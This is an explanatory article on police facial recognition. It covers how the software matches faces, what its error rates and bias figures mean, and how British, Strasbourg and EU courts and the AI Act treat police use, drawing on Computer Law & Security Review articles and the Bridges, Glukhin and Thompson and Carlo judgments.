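# Computer Law and Security Review on facial recognition and AI in policing

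## What has the journal published on police AI, and how does facial recognition work?

Elsevier publishes *Computer Law & Security Review*, a peer-reviewed journal of technology law. Its subjects include data protection, surveillance, cybercrime and internet law, and its readers are academics, lawyers, companies and public bodies in more than 100 countries. The editors ask for analysis that goes beyond describing the law, and also print shorter comments on new judgments and legislation. The journal began as *Computer law and security report*, and its first issue came out in May/June 1985, according to Finna's record. It took its present name in 2009, according to the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue.

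The journal's work on police surveillance goes back at least to 2011, when Galdon Clavell and Augustina wrote about the control of CCTV in Catalonia. The later articles focus on three European legal texts. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for private life. The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, contains the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice authorities. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for other uses according to their risk.

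In *Having yes, using no?* (2018), Kindt examined the EU's then-new rules on biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. In *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* (2023), Palmiotto and Menéndez González commented on *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on facial recognition, which concerned a man who had demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground. Simmler and Canova asked in *Facial recognition technology in law enforcement* (2025) what a law must contain before investigators may use the software. In *Predictive policing and predictive justice* (2026), Gallese turns to predictive policing, the use of data to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it, and looks for gaps between the AI Act and the Directive. The journal regularly covers surveillance and data protection, and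 these five articles are a selection.

### From photograph to match

Much of the legal argument depends on how the software processes a photograph before a police officer sees the result. Facial recognition software measures how similar two images of faces are, to identify a person or confirm their identity. Early programs, from the 1960s on, measured the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Current programs use neural networks trained on large collections of photographs to learn which features distinguish one person from another.

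Simmler and Canova break the process into steps. The police supply an image or a video. The software looks for faces in it (detection) and lines each face up on fixed reference points (alignment), so that it can compare a tilted head with a straight one. It then extracts a biometric template, which is a numerical description of the aligned face, and calculates how similar this template is to one or more stored templates. If the similarity reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen, the system reports a match. A match therefore means that the two faces are sufficiently similar by that standard, but it never proves that they belong to the same person.

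The comparison takes two forms. In verification (1:1), the software compares one face with one stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification (1:n), it compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. Police mostly want identification, which is harder because each additional stored face could resemble the person by chance. The stored faces are usually custody photographs or lists of wanted people, but Simmler and Canova note that some searches extend to driving licence and passport photographs, or to images from the open internet. Clearview AI built its database from such internet images.

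Retrospective facial recognition searches recorded images after an event. EU law calls it "post" remote biometric identification. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), investigators take a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and compare it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the most similar images, and a trained operator decides whether any of them shows the right person. All police forces in England and Wales do this, with thousands of searches a month.

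Live facial recognition scans faces as people pass a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist of stored faces that police are looking for. EU law calls this "real-time" remote biometric identification. In Britain the camera usually sits on a van or a lamppost. When the system raises an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The system deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not match. At least 13 British police forces have used live facial recognition.

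The guide also describes a handheld version, in which an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and runs the search on a phone. Police in South Wales and Gwent had it first. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, was testing it with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the practice. At least 11 of the 27 EU member states were using facial recognition in criminal investigations by 2021, Simmler and Canova report, and German authorities had tested live scanning at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018.

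The threshold is used differently in these settings. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), the US standards institute NIST, which tests commercial algorithms, calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a threshold above zero "identification". With no threshold, the software returns the most similar faces, however weak the likeness, and a person has to choose among them or reject them all. A live system needs a threshold because it would otherwise raise an alert for every passer-by.

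### What the error rates mean

The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive, which in live use means a false alert, matches a stranger to someone on the list. A false negative misses a person who is on it. NIST (2021) treats the two as separate rates. Both rates depend on the number of people in the database and on the threshold, and the false negative rate also depends on how many candidates the user examines.

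Even with a low false positive rate, most alerts can be wrong, because few people who walk past a camera are on a watchlist. In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 passers-by, 50 are on the watchlist. A system that detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would raise 40 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, it would raise about 10 false alerts.

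| Invented setting | Correct alerts | False alerts | Wanted people missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detected, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 40 | about 100 | 10 | 29% |
| 80% detected, 0.01% wrongly flagged | 40 | about 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 60% detected, 0.01% wrongly flagged | 30 | about 10 | 20 | 75% |

Achieving the second row's results would require better software. A force that keeps its current software can only raise the threshold, but the system then requires a closer likeness from everyone, including wanted people whom the camera catches in bad light or at an angle. If the stricter setting lowers detection to 60%, as in the third row, ninety fewer strangers trigger a false alert, but ten more wanted people pass undetected. Testing the software can't show whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on who is on the list and what officers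 do to people they stop.

A single figure for "accuracy" hides all of this. In the invented crowd, a system that never raised an alert would classify 99,950 of the 100,000 people correctly. Simmler and Canova write that the most popular algorithms achieve accuracy of "around 90 %", but the study they cite, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether commercial software could tell men's faces from women's. That task involves one face and no database, so the figure does not measure identification and should not be applied to police searches. The mistake does little to weaken Simmler and Canova's legal argument, since they hold that the analysis interferes with people's rights even when it finds no match.

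Tests of identification itself give far lower error rates. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a fixed rate of false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). For the August 2025 round, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* put the American firm ROC's miss rate at just below 0.001 percent in a search of 1.6 million faces. That is so low that the intended figure seems more likely to be a proportion of 0.001, or 0.1%. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in most scenarios of the newest round, which included a search of 12 million identities.

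These results do not transfer to the street. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory is better evidence for live use in Britain. It examined the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory found an 89% chance that the system would recognise someone on a watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance that it would flag someone not on the list was 1 in 6,000 at worst. Only a test of this kind can measure misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people pass the cameras in an ordinary deployment.

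False alerts are easier to count. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the force's live deployments from 6 January to 16 October, all at a threshold of 0.64 and with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 entries. These total about 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces and 2,880 alerts, of which the force confirmed 17 as false. The totals are approximate because a few rows are inconsistent. That is about one false alert for every 270,000 faces, a far lower rate than the laboratory's worst case, even though a longer watchlist should make false alerts more common.

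The same 17 errors come to about 0.0004% of faces scanned and 0.6% of alerts. The second figure is the relevant one for an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. South East Londoner, a local news site, calculated from the deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The force lists about 50 alerts in the 2026 record as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts would be only a little above 2%.

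London's streets produce roughly 60 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, close to the 40 in the invented crowd, but results differ elsewhere. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial on London's railways, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Software that makes few false matches may therefore still find very few people the police are looking for.

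### Whom the software wrongly flags

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's system scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged 10 people, and the force made 962 arrests after live deployments. Officers did not stop four of the 10 and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In February 2024, however, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a camera wrongly matched him, according to South East Londoner. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, though he showed them several identity documents.

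Eight of the 10 people were black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant"; Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing. Ten cases are few, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the people scanned were black. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone and half of the faces it scanned belonged to black people, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people about one time in 18. If the share were 30%, it would happen about one time in 600. So the force's answer holds only if about half of the passers-by were black, which is a high share for London as a whole, although the vans often stand in places such as Croydon and Brixton. The make-up of the watchlist could matter too. If black people are over-represented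 on it, black passers-by have more chances of resembling someone, even if the software performs equally well on every group.

The laboratory, by contrast, found settings at which the live algorithm showed no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity, and the government states that the two forces use those settings. But in the same guide, the government concedes that some versions of the technology, at some settings, are more likely to misidentify people who are black, Asian or female. A force that lowered its threshold to catch more suspects could therefore also change which groups are misidentified more often. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 record has no column for ethnicity, so outsiders cannot check whether this year's 17 false alerts follow the pattern of last year's 10.

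The accuracy of retrospective searches can also vary by demographic group. When the right photograph was in the Police National Database, the algorithm found it in 99% of searches, but in what the guide calls a limited set of circumstances, it was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups as candidates. For now, the government relies on a trained operator to review the list and an investigating officer to then weigh the other evidence. It also planned to test a replacement algorithm with the police in early 2026, after the laboratory had found settings at which that algorithm showed no significant difference by age, race or gender.

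## When have courts found police facial recognition unlawful?

Courts ruled against the use of facial recognition by police in South Wales in 2020 and Moscow in 2023, but in favour of London's Metropolitan Police in April 2026. Error rates mattered little in these cases, which were decided mainly under Article 8. It allows a public authority to interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be in accordance with the law, the interference must be governed by accessible and foreseeable rules that limit officials' discretion. Courts judge necessity largely by proportionality, meaning whether a measure's benefits justify its effect on people's rights. A police force can therefore lose because its rules are too loose, before any judge considers whether the scanning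 was proportionate.

### Bridges: too much discretion in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that the cameras had scanned his face twice. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes both occasions. On 21 December 2017 the force used the system from a van in a Cardiff shopping street for eight hours. The watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition while Bridges was protesting outside.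 The only match correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before.

Two High Court judges dismissed Bridges's claim in September 2019. They accepted that extracting a biometric template interferes with private life, even if the system deletes the template moments later. But they thought that the Data Protection Act 2018, a national code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together provided a sufficient legal framework. Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three in August 2020.

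The most important ground of appeal concerned police discretion. The appeal judges accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. They considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping notes and photographs of protesters, but less intrusive than storing fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automatic, it used sensitive data, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police. The judges then searched the force's documents for rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

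The judges found no clear limits on who could be put on a watchlist or where the system could be used. One document listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anybody who interested the police, and a later document left it out. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had tried the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit future use. Officers did not need, for example, reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

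The data protection ground therefore succeeded. The force had assumed in its impact assessment that it complied with Article 8, so the assessment could not properly address the risks from this loose discretion.

Bridges also won on equality. British public bodies must have due regard in their work to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges did not allege that the software was biased, and the High Court had seen no firm evidence that it was. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning misunderstood the duty, which is meant to make an authority find out whether there is bias. The force replied that an officer checked every match. The judges pointed out that people also misidentify strangers, and that the officer's check gave the force no information about bias in the software. South Wales Police had not made the sort of inquiry carried out in the 2023 laboratory test.

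In one of the two failed grounds, Bridges argued that the High Court should have ruled on whether the force had an adequate policy document for sensitive data. But both deployments took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 took effect, and the force had since revised the document to follow new guidance from the data protection regulator.

Bridges's failure on proportionality has had more lasting importance. The judges did not need to decide the point, since they had already found that the force's use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law, but they had heard full argument and gave their view. Bridges's lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that he had complained only about his own treatment on two particular days, though it might well be right to consider everyone affected in a challenge to a general policy. They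 also held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible, and that the number of people affected did not give it more weight.

That last step is open to doubt. The High Court had counted the arrests and the identification of the woman at the exhibition as benefits to the whole community, and the appeal judges saw no error in its approach. The court thus weighed benefits to the public against a few moments of processing one man's data. If the harm lies in how people behave once they expect the police to scan any crowd, assessing one person's data will hardly reveal it. The judges also declined to hear the Information Commissioner's argument that the scanning was not "strictly necessary", because it fell outside the grounds of appeal. British data protection law took that test from the Law Enforcement Directive.

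*Computer Law & Security Review* appears to have published no article devoted to *Bridges*. Purshouse and Campbell commented on the case in *Legal Studies*. Gikay's wider study of British practice, *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, appeared in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. It opposes a complete ban and recommends gradual changes, including national rules on watchlists.

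### Glukhin: a protester on the Moscow underground

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow underground on 23 August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and had his name and address by 26 August. On 30 August they went to his home at about 10 a.m., did not find him, and arrested him at an underground station an hour later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

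Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges inferred that they had, because the police had identified him very quickly, the government offered no other explanation, and it defended the arrest by citing a decree on cameras in the underground.

Glukhin's conviction violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. His demonstration was peaceful and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts gave no reason for punishing him beyond his failure to notify the authorities.

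On Article 8, the judges accepted that the police had some basis in Russian law but had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law, which let police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings. It didn't limit the purposes or the people police could target, and the government described no authorisation procedure or outside supervision. On necessity, the judges called the measures particularly intrusive and required a high level of justification, with the highest level for live use. Glukhin's administrative offence, which endangered nobody, fell far short of justifying the measures. The judges found a violation and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

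In *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, Palmiotto and Menéndez González welcome the judgment. They approve of how it eases the burden of proof, because people rarely know how the police traced them. They conclude from the judgment that national law must set out the situations that justify facial recognition, its purposes, the categories of people whom police may target, rules for sensitive data, and procedures for authorisation, supervision and remedies. They also stress that the judges considered how the technology might deter people from protesting, as well as its effect on privacy.

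They overstate the judgment on one point. They write that the Court concluded that Russian law did not meet the quality of law requirement, and they report a similar finding under Article 10. The judges had "strong doubts" on the first and saw "reason to doubt" on the second, but they based both violations on necessity. The difference matters to any government drafting a statute, because *Glukhin* indicates what a law should cover but does not settle how much detail is enough. Since the violations rested on necessity, even a detailed law would probably not have saved this prosecution.

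The article's list of unanswered questions is long:

- whether facial recognition is incompatible with Article 8 in itself;
- which crimes are serious enough to justify it;
- what counts as a public interest or national security reason for using it;
- whether police may treat pictures on social media as data that the person has made public;
- who may use the database, how police must secure it, and how long they may keep images such as Glukhin's;
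- whether evidence from unlawful facial recognition makes a trial unfair;
- how live scanning can ever be selective, when it depends on cameras that watch everyone.

Some of these gaps follow from the case Glukhin brought, so it seems harsh to call them missed opportunities. The judges expressly set aside the general question and confined themselves to his data, as the Strasbourg court usually does. They assumed that the police aimed to prevent crime, so they did not need to define national security. Glukhin's complaint about his trial concerned only the absence of a prosecutor, as Palmiotto and Menéndez González acknowledge.

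The judges also considered the seriousness of the offence, and criticised Russian law for allowing biometric processing for any offence. A law that doesn't distinguish between serious and minor offences is therefore at risk of being found unlawful, although the judgment doesn't indicate whether burglary, one of the article's examples, is serious enough. The judges included rules on the storage, access and destruction of data among the minimum safeguards, including how long data may be stored, but they did not discuss what should happen to Glukhin's own images.

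The criticism is stronger when it concerns pictures from social media. Russian law had an exception for data that people had made public themselves. The judges mentioned this exception when summarising the law but never considered whether it covered the Telegram pictures. A ruling on this would have been useful well beyond Russia, because police in many countries could search such pictures.

The most fundamental objection is about mass surveillance, because even if a law restricts whom the police can look for, a live camera has to scan everybody to find them. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition by 2022, and Palmiotto and Menéndez González argue that such a system makes every citizen a suspect by default. The European Court of Human Rights ruled only on the man the police were looking for, not on the passengers around him. The judges in *Bridges* did rule on people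 in that position and thought the effect on them negligible, in a system that deleted their data at once, but it is unknown whether the European Court would agree.

### Thompson and Carlo: the London policy survives

In February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after facial recognition software mistook him for his brother. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a court had issued a warrant for the brother for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

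No court has ruled on the policy that applied that day. The force had decided to review its rules in March 2024, two months before Thompson and Carlo went to court. It brought in a new policy on 11 September. The parties then settled the original claim, with a payment to Thompson, and the case continued only against the new policy. The two judges dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026.

| | South Wales Police, 2017–2018 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
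|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Any proper law enforcement purpose | Crime or missing-person hotspots; protection of events and key infrastructure; specific intelligence about a person |
| Who may go on a watchlist | Suspects, wanted people, vulnerable people and others "where intelligence is required" | Listed categories for each purpose |
| Where cameras may go | No criteria | At or near a hotspot or protected site, or where intelligence places the person |
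| Ruling under Article 8 | Not in accordance with the law | In accordance with the law |

The argument centred on crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, falls in the top quarter for the local command unit. Officers may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres. The watchlist for a hotspot may include people suspected of the main types of offence there or of serious crime anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. A senior officer has to approve each deployment in writing and must refuse if it would be disproportionate.

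Thompson and Carlo objected that the force could also identify hotspots from "operational experience", which sounded like an officer's hunch. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges read the phrase to mean the force's accumulated, evidence-based knowledge. They also rejected the claim that the force could scan any busy place, because the number of passers-by is not a criterion and many busy places do not qualify.

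These rules are clear but broad. The ranking is relative, so even the quietest command unit has hotspots. The listed offence types include theft, drugs, fraud and immigration. South Wales Police, which lost its case, used watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and the Metropolitan Police's lists in 2026 were many times longer.

Holgate and Farbey reasoned that breadth alone could not make the policy unlawful. The legal question was whether rules constrained officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and they quoted an earlier Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Sumption treated "how much discretion is too much" as a matter of proportionality. Thompson and Carlo had chosen not to argue proportionality. They had commissioned a mathematician's reports on how much of London was open to the cameras under the policy, but the judges excluded the reports as irrelevant to the issue before the court.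 The court therefore did not rule on whether the force scans too many people in too many places. The case also did not test the demand in *Glukhin* for the highest level of justification for live use, because that demand also concerns necessity.

Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the ruling left other matters open. The judges accepted that the force may have used one watchlist at two locations, although it is supposed to compile each list for a particular deployment. They treated that as a question about how officers applied the policy, which was outside the claim. They declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because that would be speculation.

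The judges wrote that they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge" on discrimination and could not find the policy unlawful on "thin submissions". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted this passage and reported that the judges had rejected the claim that the technology is more likely to misidentify people from some demographic groups, but the passage does not go that far. Unlike Bridges, Thompson and Carlo brought no claim under the equality duty, so a better-prepared case could still raise it.

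Page reported in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal and that Big Brother Watch supported him. No decision on an appeal appears to have been made by early December.

### Plans for a British statute

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common law duty to prevent and detect crime, on general data protection law and on policies they write themselves. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) takes its title from this arrangement. The courts allow it. In *Bridges* the judges held that a force's published policy can count as law for Article 8, though they suggested that the national camera code could make local policies more consistent. The drawback is that a force can rewrite its own limits. The Metropolitan Police tightened its limits while Thompson's claim was under way, but it could also loosen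 them without asking Parliament, as long as the new policy still met the standard in *Bridges*.

The Home Office closed a consultation on new rules in February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. At that point it was still planning a Police Reform Bill and an independent watchdog. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner replied on 17 November. Enforcement has long been a weakness of the British system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal noted that the then Surveillance Camera Commissioner could encourage forces to follow the camera code but could not make them. Rules on fixed cameras may soon be needed more, because the present Commissioner, whom Page quotes, expects live facial recognition to enter "the static CCTV camera network".

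## Does EU law ban police facial recognition, and what must a law contain to permit it?

EU law bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. It allows retrospective searches, and it allows a few kinds of live search if a member state passes a law permitting them. Lawyers disagree about how detailed such laws must be and whether the exceptions should exist.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

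The Law Enforcement Directive gives biometric data special protection, but most photographs of faces are not biometric data. Data are biometric if they are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and make it possible to uniquely identify that person or confirm their identity. A shop's CCTV recording of a customer is therefore ordinary personal data, while the template that software extracts from it is biometric.

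Kindt examined the origin of this wording in *Having yes, using no?* (2018) and returned to it in a later chapter, *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* (2023). In 2012, the European Commission proposed a broader definition that included any facial image that allowed unique identification. This was for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies. The Council, which represents national governments, added the requirement of technical processing in 2014. In 2016, negotiators added that the special protection applies only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and Article 10 of the Directive has the same limit. Police may therefore hold facial images, but restrictions apply once they use them for identification.

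Kindt objects that the danger begins earlier, when a government or company builds up a huge collection of faces under the ordinary rules, which police may search years later without telling anyone. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that storing such material interferes with private life. Kindt would extend the definition to data "fit for use by automated means" for identification. That would cover stored images, but almost any sharp portrait is fit for such use, so newspapers and family photo albums would need exceptions.

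The EU Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap for photographs that police take themselves. In March 2026 it ruled on the case of a man whom a French court had fined €300 for refusing to be fingerprinted and photographed. According to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, the judges held that fingerprints and photographs used for unique identification are biometric data, so Article 10 already applies when police collect them. Kindt's objection still holds for pictures made for other purposes, such as passport photographs, CCTV footage and social media images.

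### What "strictly necessary" means

Article 10 lets police process biometric data to identify people only if all three of these conditions hold:

- the processing is strictly necessary;
- appropriate safeguards protect the rights of the person concerned;
- EU or national law authorises the processing, or it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in January 2023, in case C-205/21. Bulgarian prosecutors had accused a woman, V.S., of belonging to a criminal organisation set up for tax fraud. She refused to let the police take her fingerprints, photograph and DNA. Bulgarian law provided for a police record of everyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution, and the police asked a court to enforce the collection of her data. They sent the court only the accusation and her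 written refusal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The systematic collection of biometric and genetic data of any accused person* (2023).

The judges held that the Directive rules out such automatic collection. The authority must verify and demonstrate that the data are strictly necessary for a specific objective, and that no less intrusive measure would achieve it. The Bulgarian category was too general because it took no account of how serious the offence was or of the person's circumstances. National law must also contain a "sufficiently clear and precise legal basis". But the judges allowed a court to order collection without first assessing the evidence against the accused, provided a court could review it later.

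In the French case, the judges applied the same test to suspects, and Agence Europe's *Existence of plausible suspicions of a criminal offence is not sufficient* takes its title from the result. Both judgments concern adding data to a police database, and neither decides when police may search it for a match to a stranger's face, though the same Article 10 test applies to both activities.

### A legal basis for every step

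Simmler and Canova divide the use of facial recognition in criminal investigations into three steps. Police collect images, analyse them with the software and then use the result, for instance by questioning the person it points to. Because each step contributes to the investigation and interferes with the rights to private life and data protection, they conclude that a legal basis for one step cannot cover the others.

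Their argument depends mainly on the middle step. When investigators search a seized phone for a name, they look through data that already exist. Facial recognition first creates new data, the template, which are more sensitive than the photograph because they allow a machine to identify its subject. The software also processes the templates of everyone in the database, most of whom have nothing to do with the crime. Simmler and Canova therefore reject the idea that a power to seize recordings, or a general power to compare police files, can stretch to facial recognition. They set out what a law should specify instead:

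| Step | What the law should specify |
|---|---|
| Collection | Type of data; their source; categories of people affected; whether police act openly or covertly; purpose |
| Analysis | Method, including the creation of templates; quality of the software and its risk of bias; databases that police may search; whether the search is live or retrospective |
| Exploitation | Authorities that may use the result; how they should interpret it; how long they may keep it and whom they may give it to; whether they may reuse it for another purpose |

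Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a coat. The police seize the recording, which most codes of criminal procedure allow. It shows the thief and dozens of other customers, none of whom knows the police have their pictures. Simmler and Canova argue that the law should name shop recordings as a permitted source and specify whose faces the police may take from them. To compensate for the secrecy, it should also provide for notification and a legal remedy.

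An officer then searches a million custody photographs for the thief's face. The power to seize the recording does not cover this search, because the software creates a template of the face and compares it with templates of the others. The law must specify whether police may run such a search for a stolen coat, and whether they may search driving licence photographs as well as custody photographs. If the reasoning in C-205/21 also applies to searches, the officer must first consider less intrusive methods, such as asking the shop's staff whether they recognise the thief.

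The software returns a list of similar faces and the officer picks one. Rules on exploitation should specify how much weight the officer should give a similarity score, and whether the police may keep the thief's template for the next unsolved theft or pass it to the immigration authorities. Without such rules, one theft could leave the man permanently searchable for unrelated reasons.

Simmler and Canova also want technical, organisational and procedural safeguards, including standards for the data and software, oversight by an independent authority (for which they cite Kindt's 2018 article) and an effective way to challenge a result. They accept that the legal basis need not be an act of parliament if it is clear, precise and foreseeable. But they consider general clauses that repeat the words of Article 10 too vague, and conclude that investigators may not use facial recognition until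 a specific legal framework exists. They write that nobody had yet developed a comprehensive one. If they are right, much of the existing police use in at least 11 member states lacked a proper legal basis.

This goes further than the judgments. C-205/21 requires clarity and precision but does not divide a search into steps. *Glukhin* listed safeguards without settling how much detail is enough, and the judges in *Bridges* accepted that a police force's published policy could count as law. Simmler and Canova base their point about general clauses on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (the body of EU data protection authorities), which they acknowledge are not binding. The checklist is also more specific about which subjects a law must cover than about how strict it must be. A law that clearly permitted retrospective searches of every custody photograph for every theft could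 address most items in the table. It might still fail the test of strict necessity, which a court would have to assess separately.

### What the AI Act bans and what it leaves to national law

The AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
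- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a serious offence on a list in the Act's Annex II, such as terrorism or the sexual exploitation of children.

Even for these purposes, the use must be strictly necessary, and a member state must first pass a law that permits it. The state may allow fewer exceptions or none. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and limit each search by time, place and person. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand, although in urgent cases police may start first and apply within 24 hours. London's hotspot deployments would not meet these requirements, since they may target people suspected of theft and need only a senior officer's approval.

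A separate ban covers AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV. Simmler and Canova think it would catch Clearview AI, but note that it leaves open which other databases police may search. The ban may soon matter in Germany, where a proposed change to the code of criminal procedure would let police compare faces with publicly accessible images online, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. Software probably could not do this quickly without a stored collection of face templates from the internet, which the ban is meant to prevent.

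The Act does not ban retrospective searches, but it classes the systems as high-risk, so they need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and automatic logs. Police also need authorisation to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. Simmler and Canova call this judicial authorisation, though the Act also accepts authorisation from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. Police do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if the search is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

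That exception covers an officer trying to identify the coat thief. Authorisation becomes relevant when the police know who he is and search other cameras' recordings to find out where he went. Simmler and Canova suspect the exception might cover much of ordinary retrospective use. They consider such use less invasive than live scanning because the police do it in response to a particular crime. It is less invasive when the police search with a single picture from one shop, but searching months of recordings from a whole city could reveal more about a person than a live scan as they walk past a police van once.

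The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this type. The authorisation rule for retrospective searches appears to be delayed too, because it is in the same chapter of the Act as the other duties of those who use high-risk systems. Until then, the limits on uses that are not banned come mainly from national law and Article 10.

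Simmler and Canova conclude that the Act authorises nothing by itself. For live use, it expressly requires a national law, so police cannot rely on the exceptions in any country that has not passed one. For retrospective use, it adds conditions to searches that another law must already permit. Apart from the scraping ban, it contains hardly any rules on collecting images, and it has none on interpreting, keeping or sharing results. The EU also has only limited powers over criminal procedure. It based the Act on its powers over the internal market and data protection, and Simmler and Canova doubt that these allow it to regulate live searches in national investigations in such detail.

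### The French court that accepted existing rules

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, took a more permissive view in 2022. It rejected a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net to the rule that lets French police use facial recognition to search photographs in a national criminal records database. The judges found this use "strictly necessary" and proportional, according to the title of Christakis and Lodie's commentary in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*.

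The rule, Article R40-26 of the code of criminal procedure, allows the database to hold photographs with the technical features needed for facial recognition. The French court therefore had a specific provision to rely on. Simmler and Canova nevertheless cite the article as an example of an insufficient legal basis, because it provides for comparison with a database but does not specify when police may run biometric searches. In their view, someone reading the code should be able to tell whether the theft of a coat justifies such a search.

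The French decision came before the Court of Justice spelled out strict necessity in C-205/21. Since the judgment of March 2026, French police also have to show why they need each suspect's photograph. A defendant whom the software found through a photograph taken without that justification would have an argument that the French judges did not have to consider. But in November 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a Czech case that police may decide to retain suspects' biometric and genetic data, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets law governing retention*.

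### National laws and the Hungarian test

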